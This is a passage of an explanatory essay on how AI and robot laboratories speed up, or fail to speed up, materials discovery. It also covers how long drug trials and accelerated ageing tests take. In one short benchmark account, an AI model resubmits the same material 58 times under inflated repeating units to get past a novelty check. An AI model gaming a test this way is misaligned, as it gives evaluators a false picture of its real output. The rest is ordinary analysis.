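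Across the whole run, only 30 percent of 353 recipes produced their targets. Better knowledge of recipes would help, but much of it is unwritten. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) says that published accounts often leave out critical factors, and that chemists may not know what some of those factors are.

### The dispute over the A-Lab

The A-Lab became famous in November 2023, when its researchers reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. They had taken the targets from the Materials Project and cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's data. The 71 percent success rate suggested that the databases were reliable and that robots could soon use them to make hundreds of new materials a year.

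Chemists at Princeton University and University College London went through the evidence for each compound and concluded that none was new (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). Their total of 43 compounds includes two that the A-Lab's researchers made with human help. The chemists praised the robotics but thought the software had misidentified most of the products.

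The disagreement was partly about how to read X-ray patterns. A powdered crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, which depend on how its atoms repeat. Software adjusts a model of the expected crystal until its calculated pattern resembles the measured one. A good match doesn't prove the model is right, because different crystals can give almost the same pattern. A crystal whose elements occupy separate positions may produce a few weak peaks that vanish when the elements are mixed randomly across those positions. If the elements have similar numbers of electrons, as iron and cobalt do, those peaks can be too faint to see.

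Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered versions of the predicted ordered compounds. Other diffraction patterns fitted known compounds or mixtures of them better than the target, and a few products were correctly identified but had already been reported. The way the A-Lab's researchers chose targets made such mistakes likely. They looked for compounds that the Materials Project marked as theoretical, meaning absent from the catalogue of measured crystals. But that catalogue is incomplete, and the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, so a well-known disordered material can appear there as an ordered one that nobody has made.

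*Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* on January 19, 2026, removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. That left 40 reported successes from 57 targets. The team reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the successes and found the other four inconclusive. Independent reviewers checked this work. The final success rate is 36 of 57, or 63 percent.

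The correction also changed the meaning of "new". Szymanski and colleagues wrote that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the title, which had been *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The corrected paper counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes, and for many targets it mentions earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions.

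So 36 of 57 measures how often the robots and software found a working recipe without having seen one for that compound. That is impressive automation, but it is weak evidence about the millions of untested predictions, because a compound that people have already made can certainly be made. It also doesn't answer the objection about order, since a known disordered compound can count as a success.

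### Testing predictions more strictly

Di Gianluca and colleagues, at the University of Florida, set a stricter standard in November 2026. They counted a prediction as a success only if the ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They chose 34 three-element compounds that at least one of three public databases listed as on or near the hull, and made them by arc melting, in which an electric arc melts pieces of the elements together under argon within seconds and the sample then cools quickly. They also kept eight samples at 1,000 °C for a week to give the atoms time to rearrange.

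Most of the 34 targets did not form as predicted. Four gave ordered structures that nobody had reported. Three of these, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were new compounds. A 1974 paper had listed the formula of the fourth, YCoSi₃, but not its structure, which differed slightly from the predicted one. A fifth target came out mostly ordered, as predicted, in a structure type already known for the same elements in other proportions. Three more turned out to be in the literature already.

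Ten of the others were disordered variants of the predicted crystal, although the X-ray patterns for three of these could not rule out the ordered form. One formed another kind of disordered solid, 11 separated into several substances, and four gave patterns that the researchers could not fully explain.

An earlier test went much better. In 2015, Gautier, Zhang and colleagues studied one family of compounds in *Prediction and accelerated laboratory discovery of previously unknown 18-electron ABX compounds*. Each compound contains three elements in equal numbers, with 18 outer electrons for every three atoms. Of the 483 possible compounds, 400 had never been reported. The researchers predicted that 54 of these would be stable. They tried to make 16, and 15 formed with the predicted structure.

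Prein and colleagues, working mostly at the French company Altrove, tried to use AI to choose better targets. They trained a model on which compounds in the Materials Project had already been made, and used it to rank 4.4 million computed structures. They then tried to make 24 of these in three days, using one recipe for each. Eight samples stuck to their containers, and seven of the other 16 contained the target compound. Six of those seven compounds were already known, and the seventh made up only 3.3 percent of its sample.

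| Test | Targets | Made, by the researchers' own count | Not reported before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| A-Lab, after the correction | 57 | 36 | none, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 4 |

These success rates are not comparable, because each group chose different targets and counted success differently, but counting alone cannot explain the gap between the first and last rows. Gautier and colleagues first checked their method on 44 known compounds, then calculated their own hull for each set of elements after comparing dozens of structure types. They avoided targets predicted to be only weakly stable. The six compounds they made in pure form were at least 130 meV per atom lower in energy than the competing phases, about five times the typical margin of the eight Florida targets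 that formed. Ordinary DFT errors or thermal effects are less likely to overturn a prediction with a margin that wide. Most of the Gautier group's compounds also had a low risk of disorder.

The Florida targets came from public databases, which often contradict one another. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another. For two targets, the databases differed by about 100 meV per atom. A listing as stable is therefore weak evidence when the compound's margin is only 10 or 20 meV per atom.

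Careful calculation does not guarantee success, however. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, Narayan and colleagues took a similar approach to sulfides and selenides in 2016 and made none of their 15 candidates. Montoya and colleagues found new oxides in only one of six sets of elements, and those oxides were not the predicted ones. Gautier and colleagues may have done so well because chemists already had good rules of thumb for the family of compounds they studied. If so, their 15 successes out of 16 show how reliable predictions can be where chemists already understand the chemistry, but are weak evidence about the less familiar regions where AI proposes most of its candidates.

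### A crystal that the models missed

All these tests start from crystals that a computer proposed, so they miss any stable crystals that no program proposed. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one such crystal, which researchers at Princeton found through ordinary exploratory chemistry. Leslie Schoop, who led the work there, also co-wrote the critique of the A-Lab.

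The compounds, GdNiSn₄ and LuNiSn₄, share a previously unreported structure type in which two familiar kinds of layer alternate. The nickel–tin layer normally forms a crystal of its own only at about 100,000 times atmospheric pressure. In the new compounds, the neighbouring layers relieve the crowding between the nickel–tin layer's atoms, so it can exist at ordinary pressure.

Zhang and colleagues had MatterGen generate 10,000 structures for each formula, and none matched. They gave another generative model, DiffCSP++, much more help, including the crystal's symmetry and the types of position its atoms occupy. It also produced no match at the standard tolerance, and at most 18 of 10,000 structures came close at the loosest setting.

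DFT puts GdNiSn₄ on the convex hull and LuNiSn₄ only 2.9 meV per atom above it, so the usual check would have marked the compounds as promising if a program had proposed the right structure. Generative models learn mostly from small repeating units, and this structure's unit has 48 atoms. More samples might have found it, and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating two compounds as proof of a general failure. Still, the result casts some doubt on the claim that such models explore the unknown, since each layer was familiar and only the stacking was new.

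An error from 2000 had made the problem worse. A different group had published a structure for LuNiSn₄ in which some tin atoms sat impossibly close together. That structure entered the Materials Project, which now lists it for related compounds too. From there it entered the training data, so a model that fit that data perfectly would have reproduced the error.

### What better models could fix

The easiest improvement is to screen out likely failures before trying to make them. Di Gianluca and colleagues applied an existing model that estimates the risk of disorder from the chemical formula alone. None of the 14 targets with a risk above 50 percent formed as predicted. They also used a machine-learning model to check whether the atoms in each predicted structure would stay in place after a small push. For eight targets, every structure predicted to be stable failed this check, and none of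 the eight formed.

Only 11 of the 34 targets had a low risk of disorder, lay below the hull in one particular database and passed the push test. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. Screening the targets by these three criteria first would have avoided about two thirds of the work without missing any that formed. The real benefit will probably be smaller, because the researchers derived the rule from these same results. The rule needs testing on new targets, preferably in unexplored combinations of elements.

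A fuller solution would compare ordered, disordered and liquid forms at the furnace temperature. Specialists already do this for individual sets of elements by fitting computed and measured data together. Doing it for every possible combination is too laborious, but machine learning could bring that closer by computing energies faster. Generative models could also propose new stackings of known layers if researchers built in chemists' rules about which layers fit together.

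Knowledge of recipes may be harder to improve, because the missing information is experimental. The A-Lab's software learned from 33,343 published procedures, but chemists seldom publish the ones that failed. Di Gianluca and colleagues want researchers to report failures too, so that each attempt improves the databases. Robots could help by recording every attempt in the same format.

Even with perfect models, chemists will be unable to make some predicted crystals. Two of the Florida samples still showed no sign of the predicted order after a week at 1,000 °C. One possible reason is that their ordered forms are stable only at lower temperatures, where atoms move too slowly to arrange themselves. With a better model, chemists could predict this and skip the week of heating, but they would still need another way to make the crystal.

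## Robot laboratories and the search for useful materials

Making a new crystal proves that it can exist, but it is useful only if it does some job better or more cheaply than existing materials. Most jobs require several properties at once. A solid battery electrolyte, for example, must let ions through quickly, block electrons and survive contact with the electrodes. Academic researchers often concentrate on new compounds, but *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* points out that most innovation in technological materials comes from adjusting the composition of known families, such as stainless steels and battery cathodes.

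### Thousands of superconductors, few of them good

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Cooling is expensive, so superconductors that work at higher temperatures are more valuable. The magnets in most hospital MRI scanners use an alloy of niobium and titanium that works below about 9 K (kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero), and liquid helium keeps them cold. Some copper oxides work above 77 K, so they can be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is much cheaper.

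*Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system called ElementsClaw that searched 2.4 million computed crystals. It picked out 68,000 likely superconductors in the equivalent of 28 hours on one GPU. The researchers report making and confirming four new superconductors. Zr₃ScRe₈ works at the highest temperature of the four, but only below 6.5 K. The limits for the others are 5.9, 3.5 and 2.5 K.

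With 68,000 candidates and four confirmed materials, the ratio is 17,000 to one. But the researchers had chosen three of the four before they ran the large search. Only Zr₃ScRe₈ came out of that search, so its ratio is 68,000 to one.

But the ratio mostly reflects how few candidates anyone has tried to make. Li and colleagues made seven compounds that they expected to superconduct, including two close relatives of the 5.9 K material, and six did. The seventh, Zr₂VRe₃, formed as predicted but barely superconducted. The researchers blame magnetic vanadium atoms, which their training data did not account for. All six successes contain rhenium together with zirconium or hafnium, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the list.

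In an earlier and broader test, ElementsClaw predicted that 1,524 known materials would superconduct above 4 K. The researchers found a clear answer in the literature for 543 of them, and 158 of those, or 29 percent, were superconductors. The large search also used a second model trained on those answers, so it may have done better. Even at 29 percent, its list would contain nearly 20,000 superconductors, about ten times the number of ordered crystals in the standard database. Superconductors may therefore be fairly common, and the hard part is finding one that is better than the materials people already use.

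Predicted temperatures are a poor guide to that, because they tend to be too high. The researchers chose Zr₃ScRe₈ partly because its predicted temperature was so high, above 9 K, and the top predictions in a long list are often overestimates. Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2*, found proportionally larger overestimates for two compounds whose ruthenium atoms form a pattern of triangles and hexagons known as a kagome lattice:

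| Compound | Predicted to work below | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| YRu₃B₂ | 3.37 K | 0.81 K |
| LuRu₃B₂ | 1.88 K | 0.95 K |

The original screening had passed over LuRu₃B₂ because a calculation suggested that its crystal might be unstable. A magnetic field of less than 0.2 tesla is also enough to stop either compound from superconducting. A typical MRI magnet produces 1.5 or 3 tesla, so neither compound could be used to build one, but they may help physicists understand superconductivity in kagome lattices.

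Better calculations would help, especially for the copper-based and iron-based superconductors, which include the materials that work at the highest temperatures under ordinary pressure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that standard DFT, the source of their training data, is inadequate for these families. A model could instead learn from measurements, but researchers would first have to make and test many more samples.

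### One cycle of a self-driving laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out and measure the results. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* reports timings for a version of the A-Lab that works inside a sealed box of nitrogen. The researchers were looking for lithium chlorides that conduct lithium ions well and have a crystal structure called spinel. Moist air ruins many of these compounds.

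AI agents begin each cycle by choosing what to make. One agent looks for odd results among earlier samples and designs experiments to explain them, while another looks for patterns and extends them to new combinations of metals. Robots then weigh out the powders, which takes about 19 minutes per sample, and mix them for 20 minutes. The samples spend an average of 21 hours in the furnace. Afterwards the robots spend 37 minutes grinding the product and preparing it for X-rays.

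A person seals each sample under a film before it goes to an X-ray machine outside the box. The X-ray pattern shows which crystals have formed. A press then squeezes some of the powder into a pellet, and an instrument measures how well the pellet conducts. The results go back to the agents, which choose the next batch.

Heating takes about 94 percent of the total time for the four timed steps. Even if the robots did everything else instantly, a sample would take 21 hours instead of a little over 22. The laboratory therefore gains most by working through the night and heating many samples together, though samples can share a furnace only if they need the same heating program. With all 12 places in its two furnaces filled and no breaks, the laboratory could have heated about 725 samples during the 53-day campaign. It heated 352, so even the slowest step had spare capacity.

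People designed the first 77 samples, and none combined a high spinel content with conductivity above 0.05 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm). One of the agents' first 75 samples met both criteria, as did four of their last 75. The researchers call this a fourfold improvement. But with only five successes in total, an increase at least this large would arise by chance about 18 percent of the time even if the agents had not improved.

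The records of individual choices are better evidence that the agents learned something. An early compound of lithium, manganese, scandium and chlorine had a conductivity of only 0.046 mS/cm. One agent traced the poor result to an incomplete reaction and raised the furnace temperature from 450 °C to 500 °C and then 550 °C. A slightly different composition then reached 0.144 mS/cm, the best result for a representative compound in the campaign. Developers of solid-state batteries usually want at least 1 mS/cm.

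Another promising compound always contained 15 to 30 percent impurities, which themselves conduct lithium ions well. The agents repeatedly tried and failed to remove the impurities without losing the high conductivity, and the researchers concluded that the impurities were probably responsible for it. The agents also often attributed differences between samples to the arrangement of the metal atoms, but the laboratory had no instrument that could check this.

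A second A-Lab campaign, on sodium electrolytes, shows how candidates drop out on the way to a useful material. *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* reports 78 attempts, 23 of which produced mainly the desired crystal structure. Eighteen of those had compositions in or near the range where a model predicted high conductivity. The researchers measured six new samples, including three from that range, and two of the three conducted well. The better one reached about 4 mS/cm inside its grains, close to the 5 mS/cm of the best known material of this type, but the boundaries between grains reduced its overall conductivity to 0.7 mS/cm. Better pressing and firing might raise that, but would require another round of experiments.

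### Where people still step in

People set the goal, choose the instruments, decide which results deserve a closer look and deal with breakdowns. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that a jammed rack or a spilled sample at the A-Lab triggers an alert to a sleeping graduate student, who can check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem from bed. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could press its start button.

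Breakdowns during routine work now seem fairly rare. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) reports that 1,000 of 1,035 A-Lab samples were usable. The robots failed to recover 26 as powder, and the researchers discarded nine more because of poor X-ray analysis. Less familiar recipes can go much worse. A third of the samples that Prein and colleagues heated, for example, stuck to their containers.

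The researchers who built the nitrogen-filled laboratory think they could have automated the whole process, but they kept some steps manual because of cost and reliability, and to keep the setup flexible. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, see wider problems in the first generation of such laboratories, which handled a narrow range of tasks, relied on rules written by people and had equipment that worked poorly together.

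### How much faster these laboratories are

Sisson reports that the A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. That figure can't refer to the time one sample takes, because powder doesn't heat any faster in a robot's furnace. Published speed-ups vary widely, largely because they come from different comparisons.

Some studies measure how well software chooses experiments. In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed published comparisons between such software and a reference strategy, such as picking experiments at random. The median speed-up was sixfold. It tended to be larger when there were more ingredients or settings to adjust, which is encouraging because real materials often have many. The figure does not include the robots' own speed.

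Other studies measure how fast a laboratory collects data. NC State (2025) reported that its system collected data on quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light, at least ten times as fast as earlier self-driving laboratories. The gain over a human researcher could be larger. The system makes the dots in liquid flowing through narrow tubes, and it changes the conditions and takes measurements continuously instead of waiting for the reaction to settle after each change. The method suits fast reactions in liquids and would be hard to apply to powders that need hours in a furnace.

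Berkeley Lab's robotic system, AutoBot, took a few weeks to find the best way to make metal halide perovskites, a family of materials used in experimental solar cells. The laboratory estimates that the same work would have taken up to a year by hand. That suggests the robot was perhaps ten or more times faster, though nobody did the work by hand to check.

A robotic lab can also have high throughput even when each sample takes a long time, because it processes many samples at once. *Inside a self driving lab for materials discovery*, a materials scientist's first-hand account, describes a system that made and tested about 15 candidates a day, so 51 candidates needed only about four batches. *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* reports that the robotic platform for metal-organic frameworks, the porous crystals that take a couple of days each, handles tens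 of samples at once. Larger batches also reduce the benefit of choosing samples cleverly, because the software must pick every sample in a batch before it sees any of the results.

A sixfold gain from better choices and a tenfold gain from faster measurement therefore do not necessarily combine into a sixtyfold gain. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends judging robot laboratories by the depth of evidence their records support, and counting valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. By that standard, a laboratory that makes a thousand samples but misidentifies most of them has achieved little.

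### Sixteen agents and one faulty record

Software can also search for materials without a laboratory, but then no physical test exposes its mistakes. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) gave 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 up to a week each to search a database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks for the one that could store the most methane. The copies worked separately and used simulations.

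They used very different methods, and the number of structures they reported screening ranged from about 100 to 5,000. Yet 15 of the 16 chose the same copper compound, with a capacity of about 207 cubic centimetres of methane per cubic centimetre of crystal. The structure listed in the database could not exist. The real compound consists of positively charged sheets with negative ions between them, but whoever prepared the database entry had removed the ions along with leftover solvent, so the simulations filled the empty space with methane.

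Eight agents had to pass extra checks, including repeating their final calculation from saved files. All eight succeeded, but seven still chose the faulty entry, and the eighth avoided it only because it never examined that entry. At least ten agents recorded warning signs, such as an unusually low density, but treated them as explanations for the high capacity. One worked out that the copper atoms carried a positive charge, then balanced it with negative groups that were not in the file.

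A little statistics explains why more agents would not have helped. Suppose every agent's result contains the same shared error b, plus a random error of typical size σ that differs from agent to agent. If we average the results of n agents, then

expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

Adding agents shrinks only the second term. In Kim's experiment, the agents' values for the faulty entry varied by only about 0.12, so averaging 15 of them reduces the random part to about 0.03. But the entry beat the best valid material by about 7 because of the missing ions. Averaging doesn't correct that error, though the agents' close agreement made the answer look more trustworthy.

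Adding agents did help with mistakes that the agents did not share. Eleven of the 16 also reported the best valid material, so three agents picked at random would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one that found it. However, those three would be certain to have a majority for the faulty entry. Kim independently checked 2,344 structures, and at least one agent had reported each of the nine best.

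A different kind of check, adding up the charges in each entry, could have caught the error. Kim did this before the experiment and flagged 406 entries that did not balance, including this one. A chemist who tried to make the compound would also have noticed, since the sheets need their negative ions to hold together. But physical laboratories can also share errors. If ten robots use the same badly calibrated instrument or the same X-ray software, their agreement is no better evidence than the agents' agreement was.

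### What companies promise

Several companies hope to combine AI models with their own laboratories. Periodic Labs announced $300 million in funding in September 2025. Its founders are Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on GNoME at Google DeepMind. The company wants to use experimental results to train AI, much as developers use software tests to train AI to write code. It said that one goal was to find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, and that it was also helping a chip manufacturer with overheating. The announcement did not report a new material. Two furnaces producing a dozen results a day would give a model very little to learn from, so the approach depends on running many experiments in parallel or finding faster ways to measure results.

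In *Material Discovery Bench*, a company called Discovered Materials asked seven AI models to find electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which could help cool chips stacked on top of one another. The company says the models found over 500 previously unknown materials calculated to have suitable properties. It also asked the models for a recipe for each material. An AI grader, using criteria written by specialists, judged only one recipe plausible, and the company says it is trying to make that material.

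The grader rejected 96 percent of Claude Opus 5's recipes as critically flawed, and 81 percent of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the plausible recipe. Discovered Materials also found that Claude Fable 5 had submitted the same material 58 times, describing it with increasingly large repeating units, which got past the novelty test. Newer models may do better. The company benefits from showing that the problem is important and hard, but its finding fits the A-Lab's experience that a recipe can be harder to find than a promising structure.

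### The study that MIT disowned

For a few months there seemed to be strong evidence that AI makes materials researchers much more productive. In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an experiment with 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company, which supposedly gave teams an AI tool in random order. The paper claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product innovations.

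In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The paper's figures are therefore not evidence for or against a benefit from AI.

Measurements from robot laboratories show that software can often reach a target with fewer experiments and that robots can run more experiments in a week, but none of these measurements include patents or products. In the survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, many researchers said that their bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, but these were opinions about their own work. A company could run the experiment that the disowned paper described by giving an AI tool to randomly chosen teams and tracking what they produce. It would have early counts of new compounds within months, but would need years to learn which compounds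 it could manufacture cheaply and which would last in use.

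## Results that take years to appear

Manufacturers commonly guarantee silicon solar panels for 25 years, but they don't wait that long before selling a new model. Some properties can only be observed over time. A solar cell can work perfectly on its first day and fade within months, and a heart drug can improve a patient's test results without helping the patient live longer. Researchers try to shorten the wait by speeding up the ageing or by measuring something that changes sooner. These methods can save years, but both have badly misled people.

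### Ageing a material in an oven

Most materials wear out faster when they are hot. A bond breaks, or an atom moves to a new place, only when it has enough energy to get over a barrier. The height of that barrier is the activation energy, and heat gives more atoms enough energy to cross it. Engineers use this to calculate an acceleration factor, which is how many times faster a product ages in a test than in normal use. *Accelerated Life Testing*, an online guide, gives the standard formula, named after the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius:

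acceleration factor = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here Eₐ is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), k is Boltzmann's constant (0.0000862 eV per kelvin), and both temperatures are in kelvins. Suppose a product works at 25 °C (298 K), an engineer tests it at 85 °C (358 K), and the damage has an activation energy of 0.7 eV. Then Eₐ/k is about 8,120, the difference between the two fractions is about 0.00056, and their product is about 4.56. The acceleration factor is e^4.56, or about 96, so the engineer can simulate 25 years of use in about 95 days.

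Chip makers rely on this calculation. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* uses an activation energy of 0.7 eV, which gives a factor of 77 for converting test time at 125 °C into time in use at 55 °C. A test of 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, therefore represents nearly nine years of use.

The answer depends heavily on the activation energy. If the true value is 0.5 eV, the factor is only 26, and the 95-day test represents about seven years. If it is 0.9 eV, the test represents more than 90 years. Engineers can estimate the value by testing at several temperatures and measuring how quickly the lifetime shrinks as the temperature rises, which takes more samples but little extra time.

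Testing is much harder when a product suffers several kinds of damage at once. An activation energy applies to only one failure mechanism, as NASA notes in its guidance on semiconductors. Suppose the product has a second kind of damage, with an activation energy of 0.3 eV, which would ruin it after ten years at 25 °C. At 85 °C this damage goes only seven times as fast, so it takes about 17 months to ruin the product. The 95-day test ends long before that, and the engineer certifies the product for 25 years even though it will fail after ten.

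Testing at high temperature can also make a good product look bad. Damage with an activation energy of 1.5 eV that would take 1,000 years at 25 °C takes about three weeks at 85 °C, so the product would fail the test because of damage that is too slow to matter in normal use.

### Solar cells that suffer from cool nights

Tests can miss the real damage, as is well documented for perovskite solar cells. The best of these cells convert more than 26 percent of sunlight into electricity, about as much as good silicon cells, but they wear out much sooner.

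Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Strain regulation retards natural operation decay of perovskite solar cells*, aged one common type of perovskite cell in two ways. They kept some cells under continuous light, which warmed them to about 55 °C. Others alternated between 12 hours of light at that temperature and 12 hours of darkness at about 25 °C, to imitate day and night. After 156 hours of light, the continuously lit cells kept about 57 percent of their original efficiency and the cycled cells kept about 39 percent.

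Many researchers had expected the opposite, because these cells partly recover in the dark. Shen and colleagues tested light and heat separately to find the cause. At a constant 25 °C, alternating light and darkness did slightly less damage than continuous light. But in the dark, cells that alternated between 25 °C and 55 °C kept about 66 percent of their efficiency, while cells that stayed at 55 °C kept about 90 percent. The perovskite crystal expands as it warms and shrinks as it cools, which strains it. Constant warmth gradually relaxes the strain, but cooling each night restores it.

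Cooling was part of the damage in these cells, even though in the Arrhenius formula ageing always slows at lower temperatures, such as on a cool night. The activation energy for ions moving through the crystal also fell from 0.25 to 0.13 eV over 14 cycles, but hardly changed under continuous light.

Laboratory light can also differ from the sunlight on a roof. *Photoswitchable isomers to improve grain boundary resilience and perovskite solar cells stability* reports that cells kept 98.7 percent of their efficiency after 40 day–night cycles under LED lamps, but 90.1 percent when the lamps included ultraviolet light. Improving a material can also change how it fails, so an old test may reveal little about the improved cell. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Instability in Inorganic Perovskites* (2026), one group made the bulk of a perovskite more stable and then found that the boundaries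 between the cell's layers limited the cell's life.

AI might help researchers predict from quick tests how a material will perform in real use. *Artificial Intelligence-Based, Wavelet-Aided Prediction of Long-Term Outdoor Performance of Perovskite Solar Cells* reports that machine learning could predict how cells degraded outdoors from accelerated indoor tests, and could identify which stresses mattered most. That could save a lot of time when choosing between designs. But researchers made the first perovskite solar cells in 2009, so nobody can yet compare a prediction with 25 years of outdoor data. *Diurnal Changes and Machine Learning Analysis of Perovskite Modules* (Paraskeva, Norton and colleagues, 2024) used two years of outdoor measurements and still described the link between indoor and outdoor tests as unclear.

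Understanding the damage may help more than predicting it. Once Shen and colleagues knew that strain was the problem, they added a selenium compound that reduces it. Under day–night cycles, the improved cells took ten times as long to fall to 80 percent of their peak efficiency. Finding that fix took good reasoning and fairly short experiments, so greater intelligence could help a lot here. A 25-year guarantee would still rest partly on extrapolation.

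### From discovery to market

People often say that developing a new material takes ten years and up to $100 million. Krause (2026) credits this estimate to IBM's research division in *New materials can cost 10 years and up to $100 million*. He runs Radical AI, a company that promises to shorten that time with self-driving laboratories.

James Warren of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, gave a longer estimate, telling GlobalSpec that a new material can take 20 years or more to reach the market. His estimate is more independent because NIST doesn't sell materials, though the agency isn't entirely neutral, since it has a programme to shorten that time.

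Neither number is an average from a careful survey. NIST's *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016) found that nobody had used a consistent method to measure the time across materials and industries, and that the time varied a great deal. The measured time also depends on the starting point. A chemist may discover a compound decades before anybody has a use for it, and those years don't show how long testing must take. The NIST framework instead measures from when somebody sets out to find a material for a particular job.

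By that count, some materials arrive quickly. NIST says that General Electric used data and computer models to develop new jet-engine alloys in nine years instead of the usual 15, and that the metals in Apple's watches were ready for sale in about two. The agency promotes these methods and may have picked its best examples. The engine alloys probably took longer than the watch metals because failure is more dangerous in an engine. A cracked turbine blade can bring down an aircraft, so engineers have to know how the alloy behaves after thousands of hours of heat and stress.

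Some of the steps must also happen in order. Engineers need a stable production process before they can certify a part, because a change in the process can change the metal. The government originally planned to let design, engineering and manufacturing overlap, but the NIST framework concluded from real cases that the work was closer to sequential.

### Why drug trials take years

Most drugs make a bad outcome somewhat less likely, and researchers have to wait for enough bad outcomes before they can see the difference. The hazard is the rate at which patients who have not yet had an event, such as a heart attack, go on to have one. The hazard ratio (HR) is the hazard with the drug divided by the hazard without it. A drug that lowers the hazard by 25 percent has an HR of 0.75.

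Suppose half of the patients get the drug and half a placebo, and d events happen in total. Chance typically shifts the measured logarithm of HR by about 2/√d. Researchers usually want a result at least 1.96 times that far from zero, because a useless drug would produce one less than 5 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of getting such a result (statisticians call this 90 percent power), the true effect has to be larger by another 1.28 times 2/√d. Solving for d gives

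d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln HR)²

For an HR of 0.75, d is about 508 events. The number of patients doesn't appear in the formula because a patient who stays well adds almost nothing to the comparison, but events accumulate faster in a trial with more patients. If 5 percent of 2,000 patients have an event in the first year, that is 100 events, and the number falls slightly each year as fewer patients remain event-free.

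| Trial | Events needed | Wait after all patients have joined |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 patients, 5% yearly risk, hazard 25% lower | 508 | 5.7 years |
| 10,000 patients instead | 508 | 1.0 years |
| 2,000 sicker patients with a 20% yearly risk | 508 | 1.3 years |
| 2,000 patients, 5% yearly risk, hazard halved | 88 | 0.9 years |
| 2,000 patients, 1% yearly risk, hazard halved | 88 | 4.5 years |

Larger trials cost more and take longer to enroll. Sicker patients have events sooner, but a drug that prevents early damage may not help them, and a drug that does help them may not be worth its side effects in healthier people. A better drug avoids these problems, which supports Amodei's view that weak drugs are a major reason trials are slow. He has since suggested, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that better drugs might shorten trials to a year.

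Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, objects that a drug more likely to succeed isn't necessarily faster to test. Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and a drug's effect in these rats is a good predictor of its effect in people. About 84 percent of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 percent across all diseases. But because fractures are fairly rare, these trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

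The table suggests that both are partly right. A stronger drug shortens a trial, often dramatically. But if only 1 percent of patients have an event each year, even a trial of a drug that halves the hazard needs years or a huge number of patients. And some drugs take years to have any effect, a delay that enrolling more patients can't shorten.

### Measuring something quicker

A surrogate measure is a quick measurement that researchers use in place of the slow outcome they care about. For osteoporosis it could be bone density, which doctors can measure in every patient, so researchers don't have to wait for a few of them to break a bone. In people with HIV, the amount of virus in the blood changes within weeks of treatment and predicts later illness well, which let companies show much faster that new drugs worked.

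Surrogates also affect which diseases companies invest in. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that American regulators had accepted short-term surrogates for about 92 percent of approvals in blood cancers but only about half in solid tumours. Companies had invested 112 percent more in blood cancers.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows that a drug can improve a plausible surrogate and still raise the death rate. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them, expecting them to save lives. CAST tested this only in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo,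 so the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

The extra beats did predict death, but they were probably a sign of damaged heart muscle, which the drugs didn't repair. The drugs could also set off more dangerous rhythms. A surrogate is safe to rely on only if it captures nearly all of a treatment's effect on the outcome, including harmful effects. A surrogate that was reliable for older drugs can therefore fail for a new drug that works in a different way.

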